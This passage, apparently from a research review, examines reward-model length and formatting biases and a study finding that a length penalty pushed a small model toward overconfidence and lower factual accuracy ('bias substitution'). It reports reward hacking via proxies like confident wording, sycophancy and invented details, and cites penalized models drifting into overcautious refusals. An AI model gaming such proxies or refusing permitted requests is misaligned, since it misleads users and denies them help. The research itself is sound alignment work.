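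The next version relaxed the rules on lists and tightened those on length. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) shows the two texts side by side. Claude may now use lists wherever they make things clearer, and the ban on bullet points in reports is gone. Claude should not use formatting in friendly or emotional conversations, because it can make them feel too formal. Responses should be "focused, brief, and concise", according to the new rule quoted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). When a user wants something explained, Claude should give a high-level summary unless the user specifically asks for depth.

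Models can follow such instructions, as the brief and wordy answers in the AlpacaEval experiment showed. It is less clear how well the companies' standing rules work for ordinary users. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. In one prompt, a user asks for three haiku from a bot that may only reply with a single haiku. Across all the prompts, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

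These overall rates also cover honesty, safety and much else, so they don't show whether answers had a suitable length or layout. The grader was itself an OpenAI model. Guo and Wolfe also didn't compare the same model with and without a rule, so they couldn't measure the rule's effect.

A rule can also have side effects. Breunig thinks Fable 5 wrote badly partly because its prompt discouraged bullet points without explaining why, so the model packed short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. This is one user's impression, and the model's training could be equally responsible. The brevity rule has a more predictable drawback, because someone who needs a detailed explanation may not know to ask for one. A system prompt also leaves the model's underlying habit in place, so the habit may return when other developers use the same model with their own instructions.

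### What each correction needs and costs

The methods differ most in what developers must know before they start. Nearly all require someone to have already noticed the surface feature being corrected.

| Correction | Needed in advance | What researchers measured | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Rewrites that change length but keep the meaning | Length bias and length of the policy's answers | Rewriting, retraining and some wrong labels |
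| Tie training | Equally good answers that differ in the feature | Accuracy after a misleading pattern reverses | A second training run if developers select the ties |
| Reweighting pairs | A benchmark that separates style from correctness | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 5.6 to 14.0 points on Easy pairs |
| Separate length score | A feature that a program can count | Correlation with length and quality of the policy | Some useful length |
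| Calibration | A countable feature and many scored answers | RewardBench and length-controlled win rates | 17 to 29 points on Easy pairs in one test |
| Removing a direction | Matched wordy and concise answers | Choice among 64 answers and RewardBench 2 | 0.8 points on RewardBench 2 |
| Fixing neurons | Countable features and a sample of answers | RewardBench, RM-Bench and AlpacaEval | Little accuracy, but much of the bias remains |
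| Editing the final weights | A list of features, with preference pairs and rewrites | Accuracy where the plainer answer is better | Possibly good long answers, which the tests leave out |
| Written rules | Which situations call for brevity or lists | Compliance with the whole Model Spec | Detail for users who don't ask for it |

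## Does removing one proxy lead a model to exploit another?

Removing one proxy can lead a model to exploit another, though the evidence comes mainly from one experiment on a small model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became less accurate on factual questions and slightly more confident. The researchers think the penalty pushed the model from one proxy, length, to another, confidence, which they call bias substitution. If this is common, it matters a great deal, because most corrections deal with one bias at a time.

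### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

The policy was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, and the reward model was the Skywork model that Li and colleagues also used. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO, using the reward

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

When λ is 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs a score 4 points higher to get the same reward. This is a severe penalty, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a 4-point lead gives an answer a 98% chance of being preferred.

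The researchers set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and trained four models at each setting, changing only the random seed. They then gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer. On TriviaQA, they also asked the model to state the probability that its answer was right. An LLM judge checked the answers.

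| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

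The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The model was overconfident even without a penalty, with a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 56%. At λ = 8, mean confidence was 84% and accuracy was 41%. The gap grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

The penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning against this reward model by itself. The runs without a penalty (λ = 0) used the same reward model, prompts and number of training steps, and their accuracy and confidence barely changed from before training. The size of the accuracy loss at λ = 8 is uncertain because the four runs varied a good deal. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

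### Why shorter answers might be more confident

Surface features tend to occur together. Language models often hedge when an answer is uncertain, and the qualifications make the answer longer. Reward models tend to favour confident wording, and can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A policy trained to give shorter answers can therefore drop the hedging without lowering its score from the reward model, and may even raise it.

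The formula for the best policy gives the same result in a simple case. Suppose the features of the reference model's answers are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing a reward of a points per unit of length then changes average confidence by

change in confidence = −a × Cov(length, confidence) / β

where Cov is the covariance among the reference model's answers. If longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. The reward for confidence is the same as before. The policy simply writes more short answers, and short answers tend to be more confident.

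The Skywork reward model had other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote answers to add particular attributes without changing their length. They tried 17 attributes, and the reward model favoured ten that an LLM judge rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

Sycophancy may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After they adjusted for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic replies. But the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts were not reliably linked to length, and sycophancy did not change significantly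 in the training experiment.

### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

The experiment shows that the penalty lowered accuracy, but not that the model's greater confidence caused the drop. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the answers their policies generated.

Brevity itself could be harmful. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) studied length penalties in the training of reasoning models. At first, shorter responses were more often correct, so the penalty mostly removed unnecessary text, but the link between brevity and correctness weakened as training continued. Stronger penalties also lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. The table above shows a similar pattern: accuracy fell 4 points over the first 16 tokens of shortening and 11 points over the next 18. However, the TriviaQA test asked only for an answer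 and a probability, so the model can't have lost much room for reasoning.

Poor training settings may also explain why reasoning models lose accuracy under length penalties, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER*. With better settings, a simple length cut-off shortened responses by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than earlier methods.

The penalised models may also have declined to answer more often. Lamparth and colleagues consider this unlikely but did not measure it. Their figures give some reason to check, because at λ = 8 mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.43, while the calibration error is 0.41. By the usual definition, the calibration error can't be smaller than that difference if both are calculated from the same answers. Answers without a usable probability, such as refusals, may have been counted as wrong in one calculation and left out of the other.

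### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the trained policy's answers improved and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

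The experiment uses accuracy on open factual questions as the measure of true quality and treats stated confidence as spurious, so its results count as harmful substitution. Someone who considers confidence a legitimate part of a good answer would classify the same results as overcorrection.

The definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests. It covers any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, and doesn't require the change to have caused the loss of quality. So a policy could meet the definition without exploiting a second proxy more than before.

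The outcome can depend on the answers used to fit the correction. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length of those answers, and the correction's result changed from a success with a side effect to harmful substitution. A length correction may therefore work differently when it is fitted to answers labelled by people than when it is fitted to answers labelled by an LLM judge.

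### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained with it writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the test can therefore be useless for predicting the outcome of training. For any strength of the KL penalty, they construct four situations with the same test set, the same original and corrected rewards, and the same true quality for every answer, so any score computed on the test set is identical in all four. Yet training leads to success in one, success with a side effect in another, harmful substitution in a third and overcorrection in the fourth.

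The proof uses answers with three features: length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, the correction removes length, and only quality matters. The features are uncorrelated in the test set. The situations differ only in how length correlates with the other features in the reference model's answers. If every feature has a variance of 1 and β is 1, removing the reward for length lowers each of the other features by its correlation with length, or raises it if the correlation is negative.

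| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In the first row, the reference model's longer answers tend to be worse, so quality improves once training stops favouring them. In the fourth row they tend to be better, and the same correction does harm. (In the published proof, length and the second feature have a positive correlation, so the second feature falls. The table reverses that sign to show the more familiar kind of substitution, and the argument is otherwise the same.)

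The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, so the proof cuts off the extreme ends of the normal distributions. It also assumes that no feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. In real text, features can't always vary independently. For example, a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

The result shows only that such situations exist, not how common they are, and it doesn't mean that fixed tests are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of error in their labels. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 in PPO. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from such a test but still misjudge a particular reward model.

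The proof also needs a test set that differs from the reference model's own answers. If the test answers come from the reference model and developers know β, they can reweight each answer by exp(reward / β) to estimate what the trained policy will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

Under a second theorem, developers can always identify the outcome if they also have the answers that the policy writes after training with the original reward and with the corrected one. They must know the true quality of those answers and which features are spurious. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the changes in quality and in the other spurious features, which developers can calculate from the two sets of answers. The theorem applies to DPO as well, since it requires only the policies before and after the correction.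 Its assumptions are demanding, though. If developers could measure true quality reliably, they would have much less need for a reward model.

### Testing two published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections for length. The first is calibration, which Huang and colleagues developed. The second, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. Lamparth and Fein led the work on the second method, so they were partly testing their own work. Each of five reward models chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without each correction.

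After calibration, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that matter for this choice, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Correcting for length can create a bias towards short answers where there was none. Suppose answers to easy questions average 100 tokens and score 1 point, while answers to hard questions average 300 tokens and score 2 points. Among answers to the same question, length makes no difference to the score. Across the pooled answers, the score rises by 1 point per 200 tokens, and calibration subtracts that rise. An answer 50 tokens longer than another answer to the same question then loses an extra 0.25 points.

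The next table shows the correlation among answers to the same prompt and how often the corrected model's choice beat the original model's after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Allen) | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
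| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made the choices significantly worse for two reward models and better for two others. Removing the direction helped four of the five models, as Fein and colleagues had found, but it caused the largest loss in the table, which was for the Allen model. Before any correction, that model scored longer answers slightly lower. On school mathematics problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of its choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

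These results show that a pooled correlation can hide a failure, but they aren't evidence of substitution. The researchers measured no features other than length, so the losses could equally come from overcorrection. Most of the changes are small. The researchers used calibration at its standard strength without adjusting it for each reward model, and they selected among finished answers instead of training a policy. When Huang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on calibrated rewards, the length-controlled win rate improved for several combinations of policy and reward model.

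### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough information to show that a correction had worked without causing a side effect.

| Evidence about the trained policy or the selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work didn't measure enough other features | 12 |
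| The work didn't measure the correction's own effect on quality | 13 |

Two of the five failures come from the new tests of calibration and direction removal. Another depends on how one interprets the effect of the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO. In one setting, the penalty lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider the drop statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

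Of the 12 works in the middle row, three tracked length, one of those also tracked refusals, and none measured confidence. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean the corrections failed. Li and colleagues, for example, kept answers at nearly their original length while the judged score rose by more than 15 points. The correction could have succeeded with or without a side effect, and the score alone can't show which.

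### Evidence from other experiments

A few other studies have looked for side effects of length penalties. Lamparth and colleagues cite one by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, who applied a length penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and the answers had become overcautious refusals. The models seem to have switched to exploiting a different feature, but Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare the refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

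*side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more reassuring. Its author and Luc Feron penalised long reasoning while training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, to see whether the models would start leaving important information out of their reasoning. The models' reasoning became more faithful in a test with hints slipped into multiple-choice questions. The researchers found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing that greatly concerned them. They studied reasoning on mathematics, so their result doesn't contradict a loss of accuracy on factual questions.

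Image classifiers provide a clearer precedent. Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in 2023 that when they stopped a classifier from relying on one misleading cue, it relied more on another. They called this a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma".

No study has yet repeated the main experiment on a large model. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The researchers tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy, not lists, headings or bold text, so it is still unknown whether a length penalty leads models to use more formatting. That seems plausible, because a list can save words and many reward models give lists higher scores. The researchers also compared only averages, which can stay the same while some answers become much more confident and others much less so.

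### Recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues mainly recommend testing the answers that a policy writes. Developers should use each reward model, the original and the corrected one, in a short training run or to select the best of several answers, and then compare the results. The comparison should cover quality and the features that the correction did not target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The quality measure shouldn't share the reward model's criteria, because it may then share its mistakes.

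They also recommend testing with at least two reference models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. Developers should fit the correction to more than one set of labelled answers, such as one labelled by people and one by an LLM judge, and see whether the outcome changes. For length, they should measure the correlation both within each prompt and across all prompts.

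Developers should report how widely the reward scores vary before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score, the ranking of the answers and the accuracy on a benchmark stay the same. In training, however, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. A change in its answers might then come from weaker optimisation rather than from correcting the bias.

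If quality falls, developers can try the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If any of these settings improves on the original, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, and weakening it won't solve the problem.

Developers can also correct several features at once, but they still have to check the trained policy's answers for each one. Lamparth and colleagues say that even then, developers can claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured.
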